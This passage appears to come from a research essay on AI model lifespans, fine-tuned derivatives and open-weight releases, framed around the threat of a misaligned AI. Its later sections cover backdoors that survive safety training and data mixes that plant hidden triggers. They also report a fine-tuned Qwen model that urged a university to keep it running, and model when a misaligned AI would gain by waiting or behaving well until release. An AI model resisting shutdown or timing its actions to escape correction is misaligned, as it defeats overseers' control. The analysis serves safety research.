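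Four of the ten most durable models are components like RoBERTa, which fits the pattern in the download figures. GPT-2 is different. It is far weaker than any current model of its type, so researchers can't be choosing it for its ability. They probably value it because it is small, needs little compute to experiment on, and has already been studied extensively. A model can thus remain useful for research long after it has stopped being useful for other purposes, though nobody uses such a model for important work.

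### What language researchers use

For *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) collected 74,029 papers on computational linguistics published from 2018 to June 2026 and used a language model to list every model that each paper's authors had run. In a manual check of 425 entries, 94.6% were correct. Because the method doesn't depend on citations, it also catches models that researchers name but don't cite.

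Since the start of 2023, 53.6% of the papers have used at least one open-weight language model and 47.8% have used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Many have used both. Dong and colleagues count BERT and its relatives separately, although anyone can download those models too. The table gives their figures for the field's three main conferences.

| Year | Papers | Open-weight language model | Closed model | BERT-era model |
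|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,430 | 23% | 33% | 82% |
| 2024 | 3,139 | 67% | 62% | 59% |
| 2025 | 4,955 | 82% | 65% | 44% |
| 2026, to June | 2,650 | 88% | 65% | 31% |

The last column shows that the share of papers using a BERT-era model almost halved between 2023 and 2025, but the number of such papers rose. The conferences published twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2023, and multiplying the columns gives about 1,990 papers with a BERT-era model in 2023 and about 2,180 in 2025. Whether these models were in decline therefore depends on the measure used, and this ambiguity is much larger in commercial traffic.

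Among newer open-weight models, small ones from Meta and Mistral appear in the most papers. Models with 7 billion parameters, most often Mistral's or Llama 2, appear in 12,198 papers. Those with 8 billion, most often Llama 3.1 and Llama 3, appear in 8,826. About two thirds of the papers that use any open-weight language model use one of Meta's. These totals cover the whole period, which favours models released early. They show that much published research relies on Llama 2, but a researcher who used it only in 2023 counts as much as one who used it last month.

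Developers can shut down closed models. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from the three large companies, 34.3% used at least one version that its developer had shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these companies had been shut down. The share is probably higher than 34.3% now, because OpenAI has since retired GPT-4, which 6,513 papers name.

Trišović notes that researchers could still repeat an old experiment on an open-weight model by running archived weights with programs such as Ollama and vLLM. It is not known how many do. This use is also brief, because someone loads the model, runs a fixed set of questions and closes it.

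### Traffic through gateways

Businesses switch models faster than scientists do, at least when they access them through a gateway such as OpenRouter. The developer names a model in each request, so switching can be as simple as changing the name.

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, sells such a gateway. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data, and that most of the traffic, measured in tokens, runs on models less than two months old. Vercel's customers are a large but particular group. Another edition of its *AI Gateway Production Index* draws on more than 200,000 teams and reports that those with heavy workloads spread them over more than 30 models on average. Vercel also benefits from the finding, because a gateway is more useful to developers the more often they need to change models.

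If a model's traffic kept halving every six weeks, 5% would be left after six months and 0.25% after a year. Customers would then abandon the model long before its developer retired it.

Some of the apparent decline may come from growth in other models' traffic. The July edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that the gateway's total volume rose by 29% in June. At that pace, a model with constant traffic would lose half its share of the total in about twelve weeks. If the six-week half-life refers to shares, a model would take about twelve weeks to lose half its actual tokens. In a market growing this fast, new models will carry most of the traffic even if old customers keep using the same models, because new customers start with new ones.

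The effect is even stronger at OpenRouter, the largest gateway with published data. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), its traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, doubling about every nine weeks. At that rate, a model that kept all its users at the same level of use would have lost half its share every nine weeks. Meta's models disappeared from OpenRouter's top ten during 2025, but they could have dropped off the list without losing many users.

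Some customers must also have moved existing work to other models, because growth alone doesn't explain how quickly shares changed. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* describes how DeepSeek rose from less than 1% of Vercel's traffic in April 2026 to second place by July. Google's share of the tokens for personal assistants fell by more than half in a single month, and most of what it lost went to DeepSeek. For growth alone to halve a share, the gateway's total would have to double in a month.

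Another of Vercel's examples, Zhipu's GLM 5.2, is harder to interpret. The model became available on 16 June and handled 76% of the GLM family's tokens for June. Vercel treats this as customers migrating from older GLM models, but the share would be the same if the older models' traffic hadn't changed and GLM 5.2 had averaged about six times as much per day.

### Popular as a group, replaceable one by one

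Open-weight models have gained a lot from this switching. Their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported that by August they had 56% of the tokens but only 14% of the spending. On OpenRouter, their share rose from 31% to 78% in a year.

Releasing a model's weights does not necessarily keep it in active use longer. Customers who moved to DeepSeek for its low price can move again when a cheaper model appears, and Vercel finds "no loyalty to specific labs" among users of open models. OpenRouter added about 1.8 models a day in 2026, and the average price its customers paid per token fell by 84% between early January and late November. An older model's price soon stops being competitive unless its host can lower it too.

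The investor Tunguz calculates in *Model Release Exhaustion* that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter go to models below the state of the art. The six models that carry most of those tokens have about 77% of the leading models' performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. A model can therefore be heavily used without being the strongest, but the cheap models people choose are still mostly recent, judging by Vercel's figures on the age of its traffic.

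These figures also give most weight to a minority of requests. In November, software agents sent 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter but made 21% of the requests. An agent sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model at every step, so the average agent request in October had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. One company that moves its agents to a new model can outweigh hundreds of people who keep using an old one, and that company also has the largest bill and the strongest reason to move.

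### How many users stay

Counting users instead of tokens avoids this last problem. Analysts take a cohort, meaning everyone who started using a model in a given month, and count how many still use it in each later month. In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of more than 100 trillion tokens, which Sina's *人们用AI在做什么？* (2026) summarises. The study described a "glass slipper" effect, in which users tend to stay with the first model that does their task well.

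*The AI Colander*, a later comparison by Tunguz, found that models keep between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of their users. The higher figure is for the most loyal cohorts at month five. Software companies typically keep about 90% of their customers over the same period, and mobile games keep a few percent.

If users leave at a constant rate, 40% retention after five months implies a half-life of a little under four months, and 8% retention implies about six weeks. The six-week figure matches Vercel's half-life for traffic, but this may be a coincidence because Vercel's figure measures tokens rather than people.

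Retention can also be low because new models arrive every day, and many people try one for an afternoon, then go back to what they were using before. They appear in the data as lost customers, although they never depended on the model. A cohort also covers only the people who joined at a particular time, so a model can lose nearly all of its first users and still grow if enough new ones keep arriving.

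Users rarely abandon a model at a constant rate. Those who were only curious stop in the first weeks, and those who remain have usually built something around the model. Five months is too short a time to see how long the remaining users stay.

### Servers that people run themselves

Gateway records don't include people who run models on their own machines. Ollama, a free program for downloading and running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is on. Some owners open it to the internet, deliberately or by mistake, and anyone who finds such a machine can list its installed models. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys surveyed publicly reachable Ollama hosts in early 2026.

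A survey of this kind can find old models that no longer appear in anyone's traffic figures, but it shows only that they are installed, not that they are in use. Ollama keeps models on disk and loads one into memory only when it receives a request for it, so a machine could list Llama 2 for two years without running it once. Repeated scans would show how long owners keep a model installed, which can be far longer than they use it, because they have little reason to delete old files. But home internet connections often change address, so a scanner may count one long-lived machine as several that each lasted a few weeks.

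Scanners also reach an unrepresentative set of machines. A bank or hospital that runs a model for confidential work will normally keep it behind a firewall, where a public scan misses it. These organisations often have to test a model at length before using it, so they have more reason than a hobbyist to keep an old one. Missing them makes old models look less popular than they are. Forgotten servers, like the forgotten script in Longpre and colleagues' example, make old models look more popular, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

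### Models built into hardware

The company Taalas has made a chip with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its design. An ordinary chip loads a model's weights from memory and can load different ones later, but the owner of this chip has to replace the hardware to change the model.

Building a model into a fixed chip ties its working life to that of a machine, and machines commonly stay in service for years. A customer on a gateway loses nothing by switching models, while the owner of a fixed chip loses the money spent on it. Chips also take time to design and make, so the model is no longer new when the first buyer switches it on. A buyer has to believe that the model will be good enough for a particular job for years, as an 8-billion-parameter model might be for sorting messages or answering simple questions.

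Fixing a model in a chip doesn't guarantee that the model stays in use. If an ordinary chip with a newer model becomes much cheaper to run, the owner can unplug the old one. But that decision depends on the price of electricity and equipment rather than on changing a model name in a program. A device a customer already owns may keep its model until the device breaks.

### Why the answers range from weeks to years

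Each kind of evidence records a different group of people doing a different thing.

| Evidence | What counts as use | Time it suggests | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's traffic | tokens through its gateway | half gone in six weeks | people who run models themselves or connect directly to a host |
| Tunguz's cohorts | users who come back | half gone in six weeks to four months | loyal users after the fifth month |
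| Trišović's papers | papers that use a model for a result | about two years above half the peak, for 2023 releases | companies, private users and researchers who don't cite the model |
| Scans of Ollama hosts | models installed on reachable machines | as long as owners leave the files in place | firewalled and offline machines, and other programs |
| Fixed chips | hardware that can run only one model | up to the working life of the chip | everyone who runs the same model as software |

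Much of the variation in how long models stay in use comes from how hard it is to switch. Changing the model name in a request takes minutes, though testing the result takes longer. A scientist who changes models halfway through a study may have to repeat the first half. Scientists also often want to use the same model as earlier papers so that the results are comparable.

The measures also cover different periods, because lifespan includes both the rise to peak use and the decline, while half-life covers only the time use takes to fall by half. The invented model at the start of this section has a lifespan of 2.8 years, but its use falls from 100 to 50 in 1.3 years. Comparing a lifespan from papers with a half-life from traffic therefore exaggerates the difference between scientists and businesses, although the difference is still large.

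A model can lose half its users quickly and still be in use years later. Suppose 90% of a model's users switch quickly, with a half-life of six weeks, and the other 10% have a half-life of two years. The model loses half its users in about seven weeks, and anyone who measured it then would call it short-lived. The table compares this model with one whose users all switch quickly.

| Time since the peak | All users quick to switch | One in ten slow to switch |
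|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 45% remain | 50% remain |
| 6 months | 5% | 13% |
| 1 year | 0.25% | 7% |
| 2 years | 0.0006% | 5% |

The two models look much alike in the second month, but if each started with a million users, after two years one would have about six left and the other 50,000. Vercel's six-week figure describes the customers who leave first. Users who remain after two years are more likely to run the model on their own machines, where a gateway can't count them.

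## Whether a fine-tuned copy is still the same model

The number of people still using an old model depends on which files count as that model. Alibaba published QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 5 March 2025. Six days later, Hugging Face had recorded 169,234 downloads of Alibaba's main file and 407,515 downloads of five compressed copies, three of which came from other publishers. Anyone who counted only the main file would have missed seven in ten of these downloads.

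Few people would call a compressed copy a different model. But other descendants get so much more training that they do different work and behave differently. If one of those is still running in 2030, it isn't obvious that the original is still in use. For a misaligned AI, what matters is whether the descendant would pursue the same goals, which retraining can change.

### Five ways to make a new model from an old one

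Quantisation, the rounding that lets a model fit in less memory, changes almost every weight slightly. A weight of 0.0137 might become 0.0125. The compressed copy has the same number of weights in the same arrangement and has had no further training, so its answers are usually close to the original's.

An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. The common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe with this formula:

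W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

W₀ is one of the model's large tables of weights, which training leaves unchanged. B and A are two narrow tables that training fills in, r is their width (the rank), and α scales their effect. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. As long as B and A stay in a separate adapter file, removing that file restores the original model exactly.

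Full fine-tuning trains all the weights further on new data, so any of them can change. Either method can produce a model with a new name and purpose. Hugging Face lists QwQ-32B itself as a fine-tune of an earlier model, Qwen2.5-32B.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually by averaging them. If a weight is 0.2 in one parent and 0.4 in the other, it becomes 0.3 in the merged model. Merging normally requires parents with the same architecture, so people mostly merge related models. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models descended from Qwen 2.5-7B, some of which came from several merges in a row.

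Distillation trains a new model, the student, on answers written by another model, the teacher. No weights pass from teacher to student, so the student isn't strictly a derivative of the teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B started with a Qwen model's weights and was then trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, but Hugging Face's record from March 2025 lists no parent for it. Distillation also works on closed models, because it needs only their answers. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable in this way.

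### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face's fall 2026 report counts more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to 凤凰网. The summer report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, counted 151,448, 4.7 times as many as for Llama. Google's models had 82,506. 华尔街见闻 reports that people published 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Four more months at that pace would add 22,000 to 26,000, so the two totals are consistent.

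In August, Alibaba gave Fortune its own figure of over 300,000. Nobody has a full list. Hugging Face can count only the models on its own site that it can connect to a Qwen parent, and Alibaba may have included other sites, such as ModelScope.

Many of these families now begin with a Chinese model. Chinese models were the starting point for 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025, according to a Stanford analysis that The Decoder reported. Most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that US organisations published between January and July 2026 were also versions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the summer report.

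That finding is less dramatic than it sounds, because the count includes compressed copies, conversions to other file formats and adaptations for particular chips. The chipmaker AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models in this period but no original model of that size. Such conversions are meant to preserve the parent model's behaviour, so an American publisher's name on a model may be a poor guide to who shaped its dispositions.

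Compression is also growing much faster than model-sharing as a whole. The number of repositories that declare support for GGUF, a file format for running models on home computers, grew by 464% in those seven months, while the total number of model repositories grew by 21.5%. People download Qwen models in this format about 39.6 million times a month. Volunteers make most of these files, since few of the ten largest model families have official GGUF versions.

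### What family trees record

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked derivatives to the parents their makers had named, which produced a set of family trees. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines the simplest kind of tree as one in which a pretrained model is the root and every other model has exactly one parent. Merged models don't fit this pattern because they have several parents.

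The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations. The original has 18 children, 13 of them compressed copies and five fine-tunes. Only two of the 18 have children of their own, and both are fine-tunes. Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern across the site, where people rarely build on compressed copies and more often build on fine-tunes.

They then compared models' traits and found that models from the same family are more alike than random pairs. Less predictably, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. If fine-tuning changed models randomly, siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent, because each would have its own changes. The people who fine-tune models must therefore be changing them in similar directions.

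Licences changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, usually to less restrictive ones, even where this may have broken the parent's licence terms. The listed task changed in 23% of pairs. Descendants tended to list fewer languages and to favour English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

All these traits come from the labels and descriptions that accompany a model, not from its weights or behaviour. If someone fine-tunes a multilingual model and lists only English, the model may still be able to write Portuguese. About 30% of derivatives' descriptions state that software generated them, and siblings made with the same software will have similar descriptions whatever their weights contain. The trees are good evidence of who built on whose work, but they can't show whether a tendency to deceive users would pass from parent to child.

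### Tendencies that follow the parent

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used behaviour to test what fine-tuned models inherit from their pretrained models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of instructions. Three runs per combination produced twelve models. They measured 32 cognitive biases in each, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

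To test whether these biases came from the fine-tuning data or the parent model, Itzhak and colleagues checked whether models had more similar biases when they shared data or when they shared a parent. They used a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when groups are tight and well separated and is near 0 when they overlap heavily. Grouping by parent scored 0.104, grouping by data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The groups overlap a good deal, but the parent clearly matters more than the data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned and published.

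Fine-tuning still had a large effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, one bias in judging arguments moved from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo's original fine-tuned version and from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5's. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the models kept the direction of bias typical of their parent model. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out tendencies whose direction pretraining had already set. Goals may not work this way, since a bias in answering questions is different from a plan for the future.

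In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) examined models' internals and found that a parent model's behaviour can often be recovered after fine-tuning has replaced it. Across thirteen pairs of parents and descendants, they could make the descendant act like its parent again without retraining it. Depending on the pair, this undid safety training or suppressed harmful behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced. A descendant that behaves differently from its parent may therefore still contain much of what produced the parent's behaviour.

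### Trained behaviours that fade and ones that persist

Behaviour added late in training can be fragile. *Teaching Claude Why* showed that a developer can train most of one kind of misbehaviour out of a model, but later training can also remove good behaviour by accident. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning made models less safe.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with eight publicly downloadable relatives on safety tests scored from 0 to 100. The relatives averaged 4.9 points lower. One of them was the pretrained model that Meta had started from, before any safety training. The other seven averaged 3.1 points lower, with individual results ranging from 14.2 points lower to 6.2 points higher. Four relatives of a small Qwen model showed no drop on average. These results show that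 a parent model's score is a poor guide to any particular descendant's, but they don't give a typical rate of decline, because the sample is small and includes models that their makers had deliberately made less safe.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, examined how ordinary training can erase a value that developers have installed. They worked with Qwen3-32B, trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence that was meant to make it less self-interested. This reduced its misbehaviour in simulated scenarios but damaged its performance on difficult science questions. The researchers then trained it on ordinary instructions that Qwen3-32B had answered itself. Its science scores recovered, but the new values faded. They lasted better if the model had first studied documents about the philosophy, or if the ordinary examples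 were part of the training from the start.

The best-known evidence for persistence dates from 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training would remove backdoors they had trained into models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026), summarising this line of work, reports that backdoors can survive further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and train against it.

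These results are compatible. The values in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment affected ordinary answers, so ordinary training could change them directly. A backdoor stays inactive unless the trigger appears, so training that never includes the trigger is unlikely to change it. Researchers in the backdoor studies were also trying to create lasting behaviour, so their results provide little evidence about how long an accidental goal would last.

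A behaviour that disappears from a model may return. *Stored in Optimizer State* cites work in which content that a model had apparently unlearned came back after harmless fine-tuning, and other work in which forgetting was mostly suppression near the model's output. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) therefore retests repaired models after further training on either the data that first caused the misbehaviour or ordinary reasoning problems. Few people who publish derivatives would think to run such a test.

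### Traits that travel through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. The effect required the teacher and student to start from the same model, as many members of an open-weight family do.

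Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues reproduced it with more animals but found that it depended on the width of the adapter and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

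*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Students that learned from a specially trained teacher's unrelated decisions did better on a programming test than carefully matched controls in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 4.8 percentage points. The advantage also appeared when both teacher and student were fully fine-tuned, so adapters can't explain every transfer of this kind. But the test measured a skill, which may pass on more easily than a goal.

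Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a set of training data can be harmless alone but have a strong effect when mixed with other data. They told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on those lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. A copy trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

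They attribute this to the contrast the ordinary lists provide. If the training data contains only Michael's lists, training can't separate the influence of the name from that of the number task. Once the data also includes the same task without Michael, training links the difference to the name.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues found it when they trained models on lists of old-fashioned bird names, which made the models talk as if they lived in the nineteenth century, and on examples of cheating on tests. In the cheating experiment, adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under instructions like those in the cheating data, but didn't change the rate under normal instructions.

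Checking each dataset separately is therefore not enough for derivatives. Someone could combine two public datasets that both passed inspection and publish a model with a disposition that nobody intended. An ordinary test of the finished model could also miss it, because it might appear only in certain conversations.

### Same file, same behaviour, same goals

There are at least three standards for deciding whether two models are the same. The table applies them to an unmodified copy of the July 2023 release of Llama 2, run today, and to QwQ-32B, a heavily retrained descendant of Qwen2.5-32B.

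| Standard | Llama 2, untouched since 2023 | QwQ-32B, compared with its parent |
|---|---|---|
| Same file | yes | no |
| Same behaviour | yes for the same inputs and settings | no |
| Same goals | yes, if it has any | unknown |

A checksum shows whether two files are identical. Old files can remain in demand without changing. The publisher of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL last changed its Hugging Face page in October 2023, and people downloaded the model 4.1 million times in the month before March 2025. But requiring an exact match is too strict for measuring use, because it excludes every compressed copy, and most people can fit only compressed copies on a home computer.

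Behaviour is closer to what users care about. Llama 2 still responds to a given input as it did in 2023, but someone might now give it new standing instructions or connect it to tools that didn't exist when Meta trained it. Nief and colleagues' wolf-loving student shows that changing the system prompt alone can make the same weights act quite differently. Conversely, a compressed copy that fails the first standard can easily pass this one.

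QwQ-32B fails the second standard by design, because Alibaba retrained its parent to behave differently, reasoning at length before answering. Between these extremes, the answer is a matter of degree and depends on which behaviour someone tests. A derivative might write code exactly as its parent does but no longer refuse dangerous requests.

The third standard matters most for a misaligned AI. Nothing has altered Llama 2's weights, so any goals it had in 2023 are still there, even if a plan that made sense then no longer does. No current test can read QwQ-32B's goals from its weights and compare them with its parent's. The experiments above suggest that broad tendencies from pretraining are more likely to survive than values that developers add late in training, and that rare behaviour may survive because later training seldom affects it. If that holds for goals, a misaligned goal that arose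 in pretraining could spread through much of a model family, while one from the last stage of training might disappear from many descendants. Nobody has shown this for a goal that a model acquired by accident.

A model's lifespan can differ by years depending on what counts as the same model. If only the published file counts, the model's life ends when people stop running that file. If similar behaviour is enough, compressed copies extend its life. Counting the whole family of derived models would extend it further, but the last survivors might share little with the original except their architecture and some inherited behaviours.

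### Updates that can't reach every copy

Anthropic could apply its Fable 5 fix to every user at once, but Meta has no such control over Llama 3.1 8B. Even if Meta published a corrected version, the models already built on the old weights would still be based on them. To benefit from the correction, each model's maker would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights, which takes the original data, some money and motivation.

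The summer report's ratio implies about 32,000 Llama derivatives on Hugging Face, and Meta couldn't contact all their makers. Some records don't name a parent model, and companies never publish many of the models they fine-tune. Researchers can try to work out a model's ancestry from its weights, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* has to assume that the sample includes every intermediate generation, which would not hold if some of those models were unpublished.

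Han and Takahashi consider it often infeasible to retrain every derivative for safety, so they propose a patch, a small adapter that is extracted once from a safe parent and can be attached to any descendant in the same family. On their Llama models, it raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. The Qwen models also became safer, but with a sharper trade-off against usefulness. The repair takes little work, but whoever runs a model still has to hear about the patch and install it, and can remove it just as easily.

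Changing a fine-tuned copy of a model does not affect the original, and changing the original does not affect the copy. For another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-4B, to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, it played a university help desk during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that the university keep it running. The Qwen3.5-4B that Alibaba published never had this training, so a report that "Qwen3.5-4B resists shutdown" would be true of the fine-tuned copy but could be false of the original.

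## How far an open release removes the deadline

An open release removes only part of the deadline. The developer can no longer retire every copy of the model, and further training can't change the published file. But the file still becomes obsolete as other systems improve. A misaligned AI gains useful time only if its chance of success holds steady or rises while it waits, and for an unchanging file that chance is more likely to fall.

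### What the developer can no longer end

In the waiting model, an AI does better to wait as long as the proportional growth rate of p, its chance of success, is higher than h, the hazard rate at which it loses its opportunity. For a closed model with a median service life of 18 months, retirement contributes 0.46 per year to h. Publishing the weights brings this contribution close to zero. The table shows the value of waiting for a year, with the value of acting now set to 1.

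| Chance of success over the year | Closed model, h = 0.46 | Open-weight model, h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| doubles | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| rises by a quarter | 0.79 | 1.25 |
| stays the same | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| halves | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The release reverses the decision when the chance of success rises by a quarter, and would do so for any rise of less than 59% a year. If the chance rises faster than that, a closed model would wait too. If it falls, both models do better to act at once or not at all.

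If a closed model had information about its retirement date, its incentive to act would be strongest just before that date. No single retirement date applies to every copy of an open-weight model, so releasing the weights removes that peak in incentive.

But setting h to zero assumes that somebody keeps running the model where it can act. If an AI's chance depends on the accounts and trust it has in one deployment, it loses that chance when the customer switches models. If customers left as fast as traffic does on Vercel's gateway, where half is gone in six weeks, the hazard rate would be about 6 per year, thirteen times the rate from retirement. An open release doesn't prevent this loss, which closed models also face.

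### Retraining stops, and so does improvement

Retraining a copy of an open-weight model may change that copy's goals, but the published original keeps its goals. The original also stops getting stronger because it gets no further training, which is the source of the AI's improving odds in Millwood's essay *Can the AI afford to wait?*.

If an AI in training has odds of success that double every year (a growth rate of 0.69) and a combined hazard rate of 0.92 from retraining and retirement, it should act now, because the hazard rate is higher than the growth rate. Publishing its weights removes the hazard, but it also ends the growth, which came from training. Waiting then neither threatens the AI's goals nor helps the AI reach them.

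Millwood asks whether ending an AI project would "kill" the AI or only end its chances of improving further. An open-weight model whose developer has moved on usually loses only those chances.

Retraining can still change a misaligned AI's goals before release, but a planned release could make the AI more patient. Suppose its developer will publish the weights in three months and the hazard rate from retraining is 0.46 per year. The AI then has an 89% chance of reaching publication with its goals intact. If it expects public copies to serve those goals, it has a reason to behave well until then, during the period when the developer could most easily correct it.

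All of this requires the AI to know about the release. Developers fix a model's weights before they publish them, so the training data can't include news of the publication. A model might guess that its weights are public from its predecessors or its instructions. In the *SurvAIval* experiments, gpt-oss-120b often mentioned its own survival when a scenario threatened deletion, although thousands of people could download the same weights. It may have been reasoning only about the copy in the scenario. Still, a model that overlooks its other copies could respond to a deadline that publication had removed.

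### How far behind open-weight models start

When the best open-weight models come out, they are already behind the best closed ones. Hugging Face's fall 2026 report, as 凤凰网 summarises it, gives a lag of two to five months on a composite ranking. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months in its earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025. Mozilla calculated a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

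The estimated lag between open-weight models and the leading models depends on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times to allow for uncertainty, and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The lag was four months by this test, and six when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher.

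Even six months may underestimate how far open-weight models trail the strongest models. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Leading labs also don't always release their strongest models, and a misaligned AI that tried to gain power might have to contend with those as well.

Raschka measures the lag on the day the weights come out. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grew by 29 days in 29 days because a model with a fixed score falls one day further behind every day, even if no other developer releases anything. The lag shows how old a level of ability is, so measuring how far rivals have moved requires the difference in scores.

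The table uses Epoch AI's scores to measure that difference. It compares each of four open-weight models with a leading closed model released around the same time, and then with two models from April 2026, the closed GPT-5.5 Pro and the open Kimi K2.6. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart on Epoch AI's scale.

| Open-weight model | Released | Points behind at release | Behind GPT-5.5 Pro | Behind Kimi K2.6 |
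|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 13 (GPT-4) | 46 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 5 (o3) | 17 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 7 (Grok 4) | 19 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 11 | 3 |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so the gaps at release are approximate, but the later gaps for the three older models are too large for that uncertainty to explain. Newer open-weight models had also overtaken those three. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open model sets off talk of open models catching up. Each of these releases narrows the gap for open-weight models as a group and pushes all the earlier ones further down the ranking.

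A single index also hides large differences between tasks. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69%, Claude Fable 5 solved 70%, and the leading model solved 74%, according to 凤凰网. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, while most of the open models scored below 10%. An open model would therefore start nearly level with its closed rivals if its plan required only good programming, but far behind them if it required original science.

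The lag also doesn't show whether a model is capable enough for people to find it useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but people gave R1 and Kimi K3 very different work even though their lags at release differed by only 35 days.

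### Why a fixed file loses ground

Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. The best open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, so the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the trend continued, closed models could handle tasks eight times as long as an open-weight model that started with that lag after one year, and 36 times as long after two. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models improve even faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months, which makes older releases obsolete sooner.

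When rival models can complete longer tasks, people move their work to them, along with the passwords, budgets and permissions the work requires. The old model then has fewer opportunities, which lowers its chance of success. The rivals' longer task length doesn't lower that chance by itself. If other misaligned AIs also seek power, the newer ones are stronger competitors for it.

Defenders get better models too. A software flaw that only a few systems could find in 2026 may be easy for a checking program to find in 2028, and the software's owner can then fix it before the old model exploits it. A monitor built on a newer model may also detect tricks that worked on its predecessor. The old model can read about these changes online, but it has to plan around them with the abilities it had at release.

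Publication also puts an AI that waits at a disadvantage. Researchers can study the weights for as long as they like, try millions of prompts on them, and share whatever exposes the model, so the longer it waits, the more they can learn about its habits. After a closed model is retired, its developer can still study it this way, but outsiders can't.

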